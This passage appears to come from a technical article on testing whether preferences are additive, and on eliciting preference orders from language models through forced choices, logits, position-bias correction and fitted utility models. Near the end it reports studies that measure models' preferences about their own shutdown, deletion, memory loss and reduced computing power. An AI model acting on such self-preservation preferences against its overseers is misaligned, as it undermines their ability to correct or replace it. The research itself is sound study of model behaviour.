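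If the fares include all real numbers in a range, no utility function of any form represents the order. With such a function, there would be an interval at each fare between the values of the nine-hour and eight-hour flights. Intervals for different fares could not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, but there are more real fares than rational numbers. The obstacle is how the order arranges the indifference classes. Gonzales attributes such failures to having more indifference classes than real numbers, but that can't be the explanation here, because there are exactly as many pairs of real numbers as real numbers. If fares are restricted to rational numbers, some utility function does exist, but the argument with δ still rules out one that is a sum of separate utilities.

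The lexicographic agent satisfies every other axiom of the two-attribute theorem. Its preferences form a weak order and satisfy independence, and the Thomsen and Archimedean conditions hold trivially because they concern ties between different flights, which this agent never has. In *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, Gonzales therefore restates the Archimedean condition with preferences in place of ties, so that each step of a sequence must matter at least as much as a fixed change in the other attribute. The fares $300, $250, $225, $212.50 and so on, halving the distance to $200 each time, form such a sequence, because the agent prefers a nine-hour flight at each fare to an eight-hour flight at the previous one. The sequence never ends, although no fare in it falls below $200, and this violates the restated condition. Additive agents must satisfy that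 condition, so the violation does rule out additivity.

The same rule is additive when the fares are far enough apart. If they come in whole dollars and no flight lasts more than 24 hours, then

U = −25 × price − hours

reproduces the agent's choices, because one dollar outweighs the whole range of durations. Solvability still fails. An observer with a finite list of flights cannot distinguish absolute priority from a very large weight on price.

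Priority for a discrete attribute works similarly. In one of Gonzales's examples, the agent adds three attributes, two with levels between 0 and 1 and a third with levels 0, 4 and 9. If the third is cabin class and the other two score price and duration, then price and duration together contribute at most 2 points. Cabin class therefore decides every comparison between different cabins, even though the preferences are a sum by definition. Cabin values of 0, 3 and 50 would give the same order. So would a second formula that Gonzales gives, in which price and duration count double in the middle cabin and triple in the top one. The agent's choices can't reveal such a difference in weight because they involve no trade-offs between cabins.

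The agent in the previous section that always took business class over economy violated the Archimedean condition only because vouchers had no upper limit. If vouchers and fares are capped, additive utilities can represent its preferences, provided the utility gap between business class and economy is larger than the gap between the best and worst amounts of money.

### When only some attributes are solvable

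Purchases usually combine nearly continuous attributes, such as price, with discrete ones. Gonzales asked how many attributes must be solvable for the usual axioms to guarantee an additive representation.

If unrestricted solvability holds on at least three attributes, then weak order, independence and the Archimedean condition are enough to give separate utilities, however coarse the other attributes are. If it holds on only two, the Thomsen condition must also hold on those two. The coarse attributes need no intermediate levels because the observer can measure them with the solvable ones. For example, the flight agent is indifferent between ($300, 8 h, non-refundable) and ($380, 8 h, refundable), so refundability is worth the same to it as a drop in fare from $380 to $300. The observer finds this tie by varying only the fare, and independence ensures that the same two fares produce a tie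 at every duration.

With two solvable attributes out of three, independence does not imply the Thomsen condition. Gonzales proves this by constructing preferences over two continuous attributes and a third that has only two levels. A simpler formula shows how it can happen. Let x be the saving on a $400 fare in hundreds of dollars, let y be the hours saved on a ten-hour flight, let r be 1 for refundable tickets and 0 for others, and let

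U = x + y + 0.1 × sin(2πx) × sin²(πy) + r.

The sine terms add a small ripple that repeats every $100 and every hour, too gentle to stop U from rising with x and y. Refundability is worth exactly $100 or exactly one hour. When the agent trades it for money or time, the ripple is the same on both sides of the tie, so independence holds throughout. But the Thomsen condition fails among non-refundable flights:

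- ($375, 10 h) ties with ($400, 9¾ h), both at 0.25;
- ($400, 9½ h) ties with ($350, 10 h), both at 0.5;
- ($375, 9½ h) should therefore tie with ($350, 9¾ h), but they score 0.85 and 0.75.

The baggage allowance in the previous section could replace the Thomsen condition because it was continuous, so the observer could choose an allowance worth any small amount of time. A partial refund worth $25 would expose the ripple in the same way. The agent would be indifferent between this refund and a $25 discount on a ten-hour flight but would prefer the discount on a 9½-hour flight, which violates independence. If only full refunds are on sale, the observer can't make this comparison. So for an agent that chooses by price, duration and refundability, the observer must test the Thomsen condition on price and duration even though three attributes matter.

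Restricted solvability on two attributes is weaker still, because their ranges may be too short to offset a change in the third. Gonzales's example has two scores between 1 and 2. The total is x + y for one level of the third attribute and exp(x + y) − 4 for the other. If the third attribute is refundability, the trade-offs between the scores follow a sum within each kind of ticket, and independence holds. A refundable flight always beats a non-refundable one with which it shares a score, so independence cannot connect the two scales. Ties between flights that share neither score can:

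- (2, 1.39, non-refundable) ties with (1, 1, refundable) at about 3.39;
- (1.08, 1, refundable) ties with (2, 2, non-refundable) at about 4.

If the preferences could be represented by a sum of separate utilities, these ties would imply that the non-refundable flights (1.08, 1.39) and (1, 2) are equally good, but they score about 2.47 and 3. Gonzales rules out such cases with a "scaling" axiom, a special case of cancellation. With four or more attributes, he also requires that chains of ties connect the levels of each coarse attribute, except possibly the last.

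When only one attribute is solvable, no fixed list of familiar conditions is enough to guarantee that preferences split into separate utilities. The cancellation condition of order m applies to m + 1 comparisons in which every attribute level appears equally often on the left and on the right. It requires that if the left option is at least as good in the first m comparisons, it is not strictly better in the last. Independence is a case of order 1, double cancellation is a case of order 2, and general cancellation covers every order. Gonzales's later paper *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* proves that, with two attributes, the condition of order m does not imply the condition of order m + 1 for any even m.

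He had earlier given an example that satisfies independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition, but is not additive. In flight terms, a price score x can be any real number, and there are four cabins. Economy scores x, premium economy x + 2, business x + 4, and first class x + 6 + d²/2, where d is the distance from x to the nearest even number. Three ties hold:

- (0, first) and (2, business), at 6;
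- (2, economy) and (0, premium economy), at 2;
- (0.5, premium economy) and (2.5, economy), at 2.5.

If the score were a sum of separate utilities, everything would cancel except (0.5, first) and (2.5, business), which would have to tie, but they score 6.625 and 6.5. The Thomsen condition does not detect this failure because the ripple in first class repeats every 2 points, which is exactly the spacing of the other cabins.

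*Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* also identifies a special case in which independence alone suffices, though the utilities are less tightly determined than usual. An example is an agent that considers only fare, which is continuous, and whether a ticket is refundable. Suppose a $300 non-refundable ticket ties with a $380 refundable one, and a $380 non-refundable ticket ties with a $480 refundable one. For the utilities to add, the steps from $300 to $380 and from $380 to $480 must be equally valuable, and a suitable price curve can always make them so. The observer can draw any falling curve between $300 and $380, and the ties determine the rest. So the agent's choices over these two attributes remain additive even if it pays more for refundability on expensive tickets. Evidence of an interaction would require a third attribute or more levels of refundability.

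### Why choices alone cannot refute solvability

Two choices can refute independence, because it is a claim about every pair of outcomes and one reversal is a counterexample. Restricted solvability requires only that a matching level exist, so refuting it means ruling out every level. Refundability has only two levels, so this takes two comparisons. For a continuous fare it is impossible, because even after a thousand comparisons with the target, there are untested fares between the highest fare at which the eight-hour flight was better and the lowest at which it was worse, and one of them may be the match.

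If fares come in whole cents, the search does end, but it may fail to find an exact match only because cents are too coarse. The flight agent values one minute at 83⅓ cents, so a flight of eight hours and one minute at $250 has no exact match among eight-hour flights. A fare of $250.83 is slightly too low, and $250.84 is slightly too high. In practice, an observer must accept a match within some tolerance.

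Finite data also cannot confirm restricted solvability, which requires a match for every bracketed target. This does not by itself show that the axiom has no empirical content. Fagot, Adams and Robinson (1970) studied this kind of question in *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement* by comparing axiom systems on finite models. Adams later continued the work for theories of subjective probability in *On the Empirical Status of Measurement Axioms*.

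Wakker draws on the 1970 study to argue that an axiom's content depends on which other axioms accompany it. Solvability combined with weak order and independence implies cancellation conditions that finite data can refute, as in his example of 27 outcomes. He reports that Gebhard Fuhrken and Marcel Richter removed this effect in 1988 by assuming all the cancellation conditions. Continuity then adds nothing that observations could contradict, but there are infinitely many conditions to test.

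Wakker is more cautious about other combinations. Fagot and colleagues consider a case with non-necessary conditions besides continuity, and Wakker finds it unclear whether continuity is purely technical there. He treats the Archimedean condition as technical in his own setting, but cites an example by Louis Narens in which an Archimedean condition adds empirical content. Köbberling and Wakker, in a 2003 passage quoted by Ghosh and colleagues, argued for assuming solvability directly instead of continuity, because it is unclear what else continuity implies for finite data.

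If an AI system's observed choices violate a cancellation condition but not weak order or independence, its preferences can't be additive. The violation doesn't show which other axiom fails. It could be restricted solvability, or independence at levels the observer never tested.

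## Obtaining a preference order from an AI system's choices

The axioms concern a relation ≽ between outcomes, but an AI system produces only answers. An observer has to turn those answers into a weak order before testing whether the order is additive. If the answers contain cycles or change with the wording of the question, a cancellation test may fail for reasons unrelated to how the attributes combine.

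### Forced choices and repeated sampling

The usual method is a forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a language model, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The 500 outcomes they described ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact. For flights, the descriptions would give each option's price, duration and refund terms.

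Language models usually choose their answers at random, so the same question can get different answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most questions ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and pooled the results to get the proportion of times the system chose each option in a pair. The natural rule is that x ≽ y if the system chooses x at least half the time.

Sampling error can produce apparent cycles when the proportions are close to half. Suppose a system ranks all flights consistently but picks the better of any two only 60% of the time. With twenty answers per pair, the majority favours the worse flight in about 13% of pairs, and another 12% are tied. Any three flights would then show a strict cycle about 8.5% of the time, although the system's ranking contains no cycles. A hundred answers per pair would reduce this to under 2%.

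### Reading the probabilities from the logits

Repeated sampling is unnecessary if the observer can see the model's logits. These are the raw scores that a language model gives to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If u_i is the logit of token i, the model produces it with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how random the output is. For the answers A and B, the logarithm of the odds is (u_A − u_B)/τ, so a single run of the model gives the exact odds.

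Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is the conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for human choices. In that model, every option has a fixed utility plus a random error, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Let the utilities be the logits, and let the errors be τ times independent draws ε from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). For a given error on option i, the probability that every other option falls short is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging this product over all possible errors on option i gives

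1 / Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ),

which is P(i). With human choosers, economists must infer the utilities and assume a distribution for the errors. Here they can read the utilities directly, and the sampling rule fixes the distribution.

The proof holds for any logits, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. A model whose choices among three flights form a cycle still satisfies the formula in each of the three prompts, because a flight's utility can differ between prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat consistency between prompts as an empirical question. They gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They read the logits of the seven open-weight models and relied mainly on repeated answers from the five proprietary ones. None of the models reasoned before answering.

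Their completeness index is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters offered. It was at least 0.96 for ten models, but 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B. The index measures whether the model follows the answer format. A forced choice can't test whether preferences are complete, as a weak order requires, because a model with no settled comparison between two options still has to name a letter.

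When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, all twelve models always favoured it. Buchanan and Foster also tested transitivity on sets of three portfolios where the first two comparisons implied an answer to the third. The third comparison matched the implied answer in every case for four models and in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest score.

### Removing position bias

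To measure position bias, Buchanan and Foster had each model choose between two copies of the same portfolio, labelled with different letters. An unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of their probability, on average, on one of the letters.

They correct for this by asking each question in both orders. Let Δu be the log-odds of answering A rather than B, and let Δu′ be the log-odds after the options swap places. A bias towards one letter affects both in the same way, while a preference between the portfolios changes sign, so

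Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′)

keeps the preference and removes the bias, provided the bias is equally strong in both orders.

Suppose a model favours flight x over flight y by 1 unit of log-odds and the letter A by 8 units. The log-odds of answering A are 9 when x comes first and 7 when y does, and half the difference between these gives the preference of 1 unit. An observer who sees only the answers would see the model answer A almost every time in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the model chooses x 50.04% of the time, so it would appear indifferent between the flights.

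When a model gives the same letter in both orders of the options, Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and always the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. This is good evidence that position bias determines the answer when options are close in value, but it doesn't establish exact indifference. If GPT-4o also answered A in both orders for $3,100 against the car, while preferring $3,100 to $3,000, its apparent indifference would not be transitive.

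Small changes can also help distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. If an agent is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, one more dollar should make it prefer the money. An agent that can't compare them may keep answering A after the sum has risen by hundreds of dollars, but so may an agent with a weak preference and a strong position bias. Logits can help separate these two cases because they show whether the preference changes gradually while the bias keeps the answer the same.

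### Fitting utilities to the choices

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so researchers usually ask about some of them and fit a utility to the answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome i a score θ_i and sets

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

If the flight agent from the first section followed this rule with U as its score, it would choose flight B over flight A 62% of the time and flight C over flight A 69% of the time. For two options, the formula has the same form as the one for logits. The added assumption that an outcome keeps the same score in every comparison forces the fitted preferences to be a weak order.

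The Thurstonian model used by Mazeika and colleagues instead draws each outcome's utility from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². Then

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The separate variances allow a model to judge some outcomes less steadily than others. Fitting means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Mazeika and colleagues started with randomly chosen pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

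They applied this method to 23 models and found that larger models had more coherent preferences by several measures. The larger models' fitted utilities predicted more held-out choices, and the models chose more decisively. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in wording and option labels.

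Mazeika and colleagues then tested the expected-utility property, which requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. The average error was smaller in larger models. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to estimate them, such as how likely each candidate was to win an election.

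This supports treating the fitted utilities as more than an order. The gaps between them come from how often a model chooses one option over another. But additivity concerns only the order, so an additive agent's fitted utilities need not equal a sum of component utilities.

Buchanan and Foster tested whether elicitation can recover a utility that they had put into a model themselves. For a portfolio with expected return r and standard deviation s, both in percent, they used

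V = r − β(r² + s²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. This is an additive utility, with r − βr² as the component for return and −βs² as the component for risk. The twelve original models had estimates of β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation and one with 5% and 10%, the formula favours the riskier one if β is below about 0.0057, so the models' estimates imply different investments.

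Buchanan and Foster then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards β = 0.0001 and another towards β = 0.0045. On portfolio pairs absent from training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their own standard errors from the estimate. The differences are still small, at 13% and just over 1% of the targets. The method can find an additive utility when a model has one, at least for single-letter answers about portfolios.

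### Whether a single order lies behind the choices

A fitted utility can predict most choices and still miss cycles among options that are close in value. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for evidence against any single preference order. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of items within each of four 50-item sets, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

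Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. Write p_ij for the probability of choosing i over j. If p_ij and p_jk are both at least ½, the condition requires

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk).

Any model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed errors must satisfy this condition, because the score gap between i and k is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall and compared it with simulated choices from a single order, without assuming a particular curve for converting score gaps to probabilities. They rejected the single order for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. With wording and presentation order fixed, the violations were significant in every combination (p < 0.01).

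This doesn't rule out a weak order in every case. Suppose three flights have Thurstonian means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The system chooses the first over the second 92% of the time, the second over the third 58% of the time and the first over the third 65% of the time. The majorities are transitive, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because 65% is less than 92%. Thurstonian models are guaranteed to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the variances are equal, though Chawla and colleagues say that all of them satisfy it. Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ.

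A cycle in the majority choices is more serious, because no set of Thurstonian means can produce one. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such cycles come from mixing several transitive orders. For example, suppose a system ranks three flights as A, B, C a third of the time, as B, C, A another third, and as C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

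They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, with

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))],

where π_k is the share of choices that follow order k and α_k is the share of those made at random. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single order in most cases. The effective number of orders ranged from 1 to 4.89, and Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

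Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the separate orders. Several orders also don't always mean several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its fitted orders and 41st in the main one, although city populations are a matter of fact. A purchasing agent could show the same pattern because it misreads one airline's refund terms. Mixtures of orders can also look like interactions between attributes.

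The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* doesn't contradict these results. The outcomes it compared differed enormously in importance, so most random triples were easy to rank, whereas ranking 50 jokes involves many close comparisons. Cancellation tests also depend on close comparisons.

Adding an option can also change how a system chooses between the existing ones. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. In a conditional logit with fixed utilities, this leaves the odds between the original two unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preference is fairly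 stable but the strength of preference is not, so a tester should not combine choice frequencies from menus of different sizes.

Reasoning before answering appears to help models satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reasoned first complied more often, across several model families. The independence axiom states that mixing two options with the same third gamble should not change the preference between them, which is a different condition from independence between attributes.

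Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning are unsuitable for economic settings, but Buchanan and Foster found high transitivity in such models, which suggests that this depends on the task. Some of Tak and colleagues' tests gave the model an explicit goal. A model that works out which option best meets a stated goal will choose consistently, but those choices may not show what it would choose without the goal. When the instructions set no goal, the reasoning models still tended to maximise expected gains. A prompt that induced mild fear stopped models gambling altogether, so the surrounding text has to stay fixed during a test.

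### How far the order depends on the question

Different ways of asking can give different preferences, even when each gives consistent answers. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes in five ways, repeating each five times. The outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. One method was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*. Two others paired a reward with an increasing penalty, stated in numbers or in words, to find where the model stopped accepting. The fourth asked the model for an exchange rate between outcomes, and the fifth asked it to predict its own next choice.

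Hung then divided the variation between models into differences that hold under all five methods and differences that depend on the method, as when a model is unusually averse to losing its memory under only one of them. Differences that depend on the method accounted for 87.6% of the variation. In simulated data where the method had no effect, this share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. Removing any one model or method left the share between 77.7% and 93.4%.

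The reliability of a model's ranking across the five methods was 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods, and the same formula gives a reliability of only about 0.1 for a single method. The analysis covers five of the eight models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

Hung analysed differences between models, so the 87.6% figure doesn't mean that 87.6% of every measured preference is an artefact. A preference that all models have in common, such as one for cheaper flights, would not count towards either share. Models' preferences about shutdown may also be less settled than their preferences about fares. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement between methods for 72 entities to which a user might donate. For 36 of these entities,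 rankings from five unnamed frontier models' pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly. The paper's two methods are more alike than Hung's five, and its correlations include any preferences the models have in common.

### Whether stated choices carry over to behaviour

In separate conversations, Slama and colleagues also had a simulated user ask the models which of two entities should receive a donation. The models' advice closely matched their measured preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

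The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, two showed no significant relationship, and one was less accurate for entities it preferred, though on one of the two sets of questions this effect did not meet the preregistered threshold. Preferences had no detectable effect on performance in complex agentic tasks.

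In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the effect on effort more directly. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the work won. Judges who could not see the outcomes compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for an outcome it ranked low.

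The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could do better work when the prompt urged them to. Work produced after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and the appeal had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. An additivity test needs only choices, and the preferences did carry over to donation advice, which is another choice between the same options. But none of these studies shows that a booking agent that picks a flight in an A-or-B questionnaire will book the same flight after searching an airline's website. The safest way to test a booking agent is therefore to use its bookings, with prices and refund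 terms that the tester controls.

### What to establish before testing additivity

The tester should check transitivity using the same outcomes and format as the additivity test. This requires the original pairwise choices, because a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian fit replaces them with a weak order. That removes any cycles and may also reverse a close choice on which a cancellation test depends.

The tester should present each pair in both orders, enough times to be confident which option the system chooses more often. If the system keeps choosing the same letter when the options are swapped, the tester should record the comparison as unresolved, unless the logits show an underlying preference. The tester should also record refusals separately. Slama and colleagues found more refusals for options that models ranked low, so discarding refusals can remove more data about those options than about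 the others.

The tester should then repeat the procedure with a different wording, and preferably a different method, and analyse each set of answers separately, because pooling them can create cycles that neither set contains. It also helps to run the same test on a model trained to follow a known additive utility, as Buchanan and Foster's models were. If that model appears to violate additivity, the cause may be the elicitation or imperfect training.

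If the majority choices still contain cycles after these checks, the system has no utility function over those outcomes, and therefore no additive representation. The cycles alone don't show that the value of one attribute depends on another.

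## Testing solvability by searching for points of indifference

No finite set of choices can confirm or refute restricted solvability for a continuous attribute. A tester can still search for matches and measure how close the system comes to indifference. This search also provides the matches needed to build a standard sequence.

### The search

Suppose the target is a nine-hour flight at $280, and the tester wants the fare at which an eight-hour flight is equally good.

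1. Find one fare at which the system usually chooses the eight-hour flight and another at which it usually chooses the target. Here $200 and $600 will do.
2. Offer the eight-hour flight at the midpoint, $400, against the target many times. List it first in half the trials and second in the other half, and record how often the system chooses it.
3. If the system chooses it more than half the time, the midpoint becomes the new lower fare. If less, it becomes the new upper fare.
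4. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

For the agent with U = −price/50 − hours, the true match is $330. Suppose its choices are noisy, with log-odds equal to the difference in U. If the tester judges every step correctly, the search runs as follows.

| Step | Fare tested | Chooses the eight-hour flight | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 20% | $200 to $400 |
| 2 | $300 | 65% | $300 to $400 |
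| 3 | $350 | 40% | $300 to $350 |
| 4 | $325 | 52% | $325 to $350 |
| 5 | $337.50 | 46% | $325 to $337.50 |
| 6 | $331.25 | 49% | $325 to $331.25 |
| 7 | $328.13 | 51% | $328.13 to $331.25 |

Every step halves the interval. Six steps would leave $6.25 of the original $400, so narrowing it to under $5 takes seven.

### What the search costs

To estimate a probability p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, the tester needs about

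n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent answers. With p near one half and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 385, so seven steps take 2,695 answers. The five searches in the earlier table of fares and durations would take about 13,500 at this rate.

The early steps need far fewer answers, because the tester only has to know whether the rate is above or below one half. At $400, 25 answers would give the right majority more than 99% of the time. The late steps need far more, because the rate is so close to one half. At $331.25 the true rate is 49.4%, and 385 answers would put the majority on the wrong side about 40% of the time. For this agent, 5 percentage points correspond to about $10, so the final interval of $3 looks more precise than it is. Locating the match to within $2.50 either way would take about 6,100 answers at a single fare. If the agent responded five times as sharply to price,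 385 answers would give slightly better accuracy than that.

The tester can do better by fitting a logistic curve to the answers from all seven steps. If the log-odds of choosing the eight-hour flight are β₀ + β₁ × fare, the curve crosses one half at a fare of −β₀/β₁. For the flight agent, 2,695 answers would locate that fare to within about $4. This relies on the curve having the right shape. The formula also returns a fare whenever β₁ isn't zero, even if the system never comes close to indifference.

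The answers also have to be independent, so each should come from a new conversation, and the temperature must be above zero. At temperature zero a model mostly repeats itself, so the tester learns little more from hundreds of repetitions than from one answer in each order.

With access to the logits, two runs per fare, one in each order, give the exact log-odds after correction for position bias. Seven steps then take 14 runs instead of 2,695 answers. Fewer runs are often enough, because the size of the log-odds indicates how far the fare is from the point of indifference. The flight agent's log-odds are +2.6 at $200 and −5.4 at $600, and a straight line between those points crosses zero at $330. If the price component is curved, the line still suggests a good fare to try next. Without logits, the measurements are much coarser. Buchanan and Foster queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models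 25 times at each point of a similar test, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points when the choice probability is near one half.

### Approximate solvability

Let P(c) be the probability, averaged over both orders, that the system chooses the option with level c over the target. Approximate solvability with tolerance ε is then the following condition:

if P(a) ≥ ½ ≥ P(b) for some levels a and b, then |P(c) − ½| ≤ ε for some admissible level c.

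An admissible level is one the tester can offer, such as a fare in whole cents. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the flight agent meets the condition for this target at any fare from $320 to $340. When there are finitely many admissible levels, the tester can also show that the condition fails by trying them all.

The tolerance should be larger than the sampling error. With 385 answers, an observed rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate of 43%, which is outside a 5-point tolerance around 50%. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about 3 points, so an observed rate between 48.1% and 51.9% is close enough.

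Noisy systems meet the condition too easily. The earlier agent deducts 3 points from any flight above $500. It scores an eight-hour flight 2 points higher than a ten-hour flight when both cost $500, but 1 point lower when the eight-hour flight costs slightly more. If the log-odds of choosing the eight-hour flight equal the difference in points, the agent chooses it 88% of the time at $500 and 27% just above, so no fare brings the rate close to 50%. If the log-odds are only a twentieth of the difference, the rates are 52.5% and 48.8%. Both are within the tolerance, even though the agent's preferences have the same gap.

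Lowering the temperature makes the gap easier to detect, because dividing the temperature by 20 multiplies the log-odds by 20. So the tester should either report the temperature with the tolerance or state the tolerance in dollars.

### Telling a jump from a steep curve

If a rate falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% between two neighbouring fares, it may have passed through one half or jumped past it. Testing fares that are closer together helps to distinguish these cases, because if the log-odds are continuous, their difference between the two fares shrinks towards zero as the gap narrows. For the flight agent, the difference in log-odds is 1 across $50 and about 0.06 across $3. For the agent with the $500 cap, it never falls below 3 between fares on either side of the cap, however close together they are.

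The search can't use steps smaller than one cent, and a system with very little noise may switch from nearly always choosing one option to nearly always choosing the other within a cent. Changing the target then shows whether the abrupt switch comes from consistent choices or from something special about one fare. If the flight agent had almost no noise, raising the target's fare by $20 would raise the switching fare by $20. With the cap, the agent switches at $500 whether the ten-hour target is priced at $420 or $480. A penalty phased in over half a cent would look the same as a jump, but in either case no fare on sale would match the target.

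A language model receives a price as a string of tokens, so $499.99 and $500 may produce very different log-odds. If the log-odds jump at a round number, the experimenter should check whether the jump remains when the price is worded differently.

Buchanan and Foster's continuity test comes closest to a test of solvability, though they didn't present it as one. For three portfolios that a model had ranked, they compared points on the straight line from the worst to the best with the middle portfolio. All twelve models scored 1.000 on their continuity index, but the index requires only that some tested points fall on each side of indifference. An agent whose preferences jumped from one side to the other would also meet that requirement. Their report that the log-odds moved smoothly and in one direction is better evidence, because it suggests that the models passed through indifference.

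The index can also miss a match that exists. One of the models trained to follow a chosen utility scored 0.933 because, on two paths, the log-odds moved steadily but did not cross zero at the tested points. If the model ranked one end of each path above the middle portfolio and the other end below it, the crossing may lie between an end and the nearest tested point. The paths also changed return and risk together, whereas restricted solvability concerns changes in one attribute at a time.

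### Trade-offs with a penalty of rising intensity

In an earlier paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) looked for switching points in a simple game. They asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, awarded as many points as the number chosen, and told the models that the goal was to maximise points. The prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a "momentary feeling of pain", and gave its intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model played 50 times at each intensity. A test of solvability would vary the pain that comes with 3 points, looking for an intensity at which the model is indifferent between that option and 2 points without pain.

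On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the 3 points when the pain was mild and gave them up when it was severe. Restricted solvability therefore requires that each model be indifferent at some level of pain in between. On the verbal scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from always taking the points to always giving them up between two neighbouring descriptions of pain. There may be no phrase between those two that would make it indifferent.

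Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity on both scales. No tested intensity made the painful option preferable, so the levels don't bracket the target and the results can't count against restricted solvability. But both models chose 3 every time in a control game that didn't mention pain. If "no pain" counts as a level, the preference reverses between no pain and an intensity of 1, and the tester would have to try intensities such as 0.5 and 0.1. If a model rejected even the slightest pain, its utility for pain would jump at zero, which is compatible with additive preferences. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness explains the avoidance. They kept the points fixed, so their results can't show whether the models give avoiding pain absolute priority or just a large weight. Offering 30 or 3,000 points for the painful option would help distinguish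 the two.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with consequences for the AI system itself, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, and added a version in which choosing 2 earned free time. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, with 50 answers at each of eleven intensities from 0 to 10. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and in 15 of these the fitted curve crossed one half between intensities 0 and 10.

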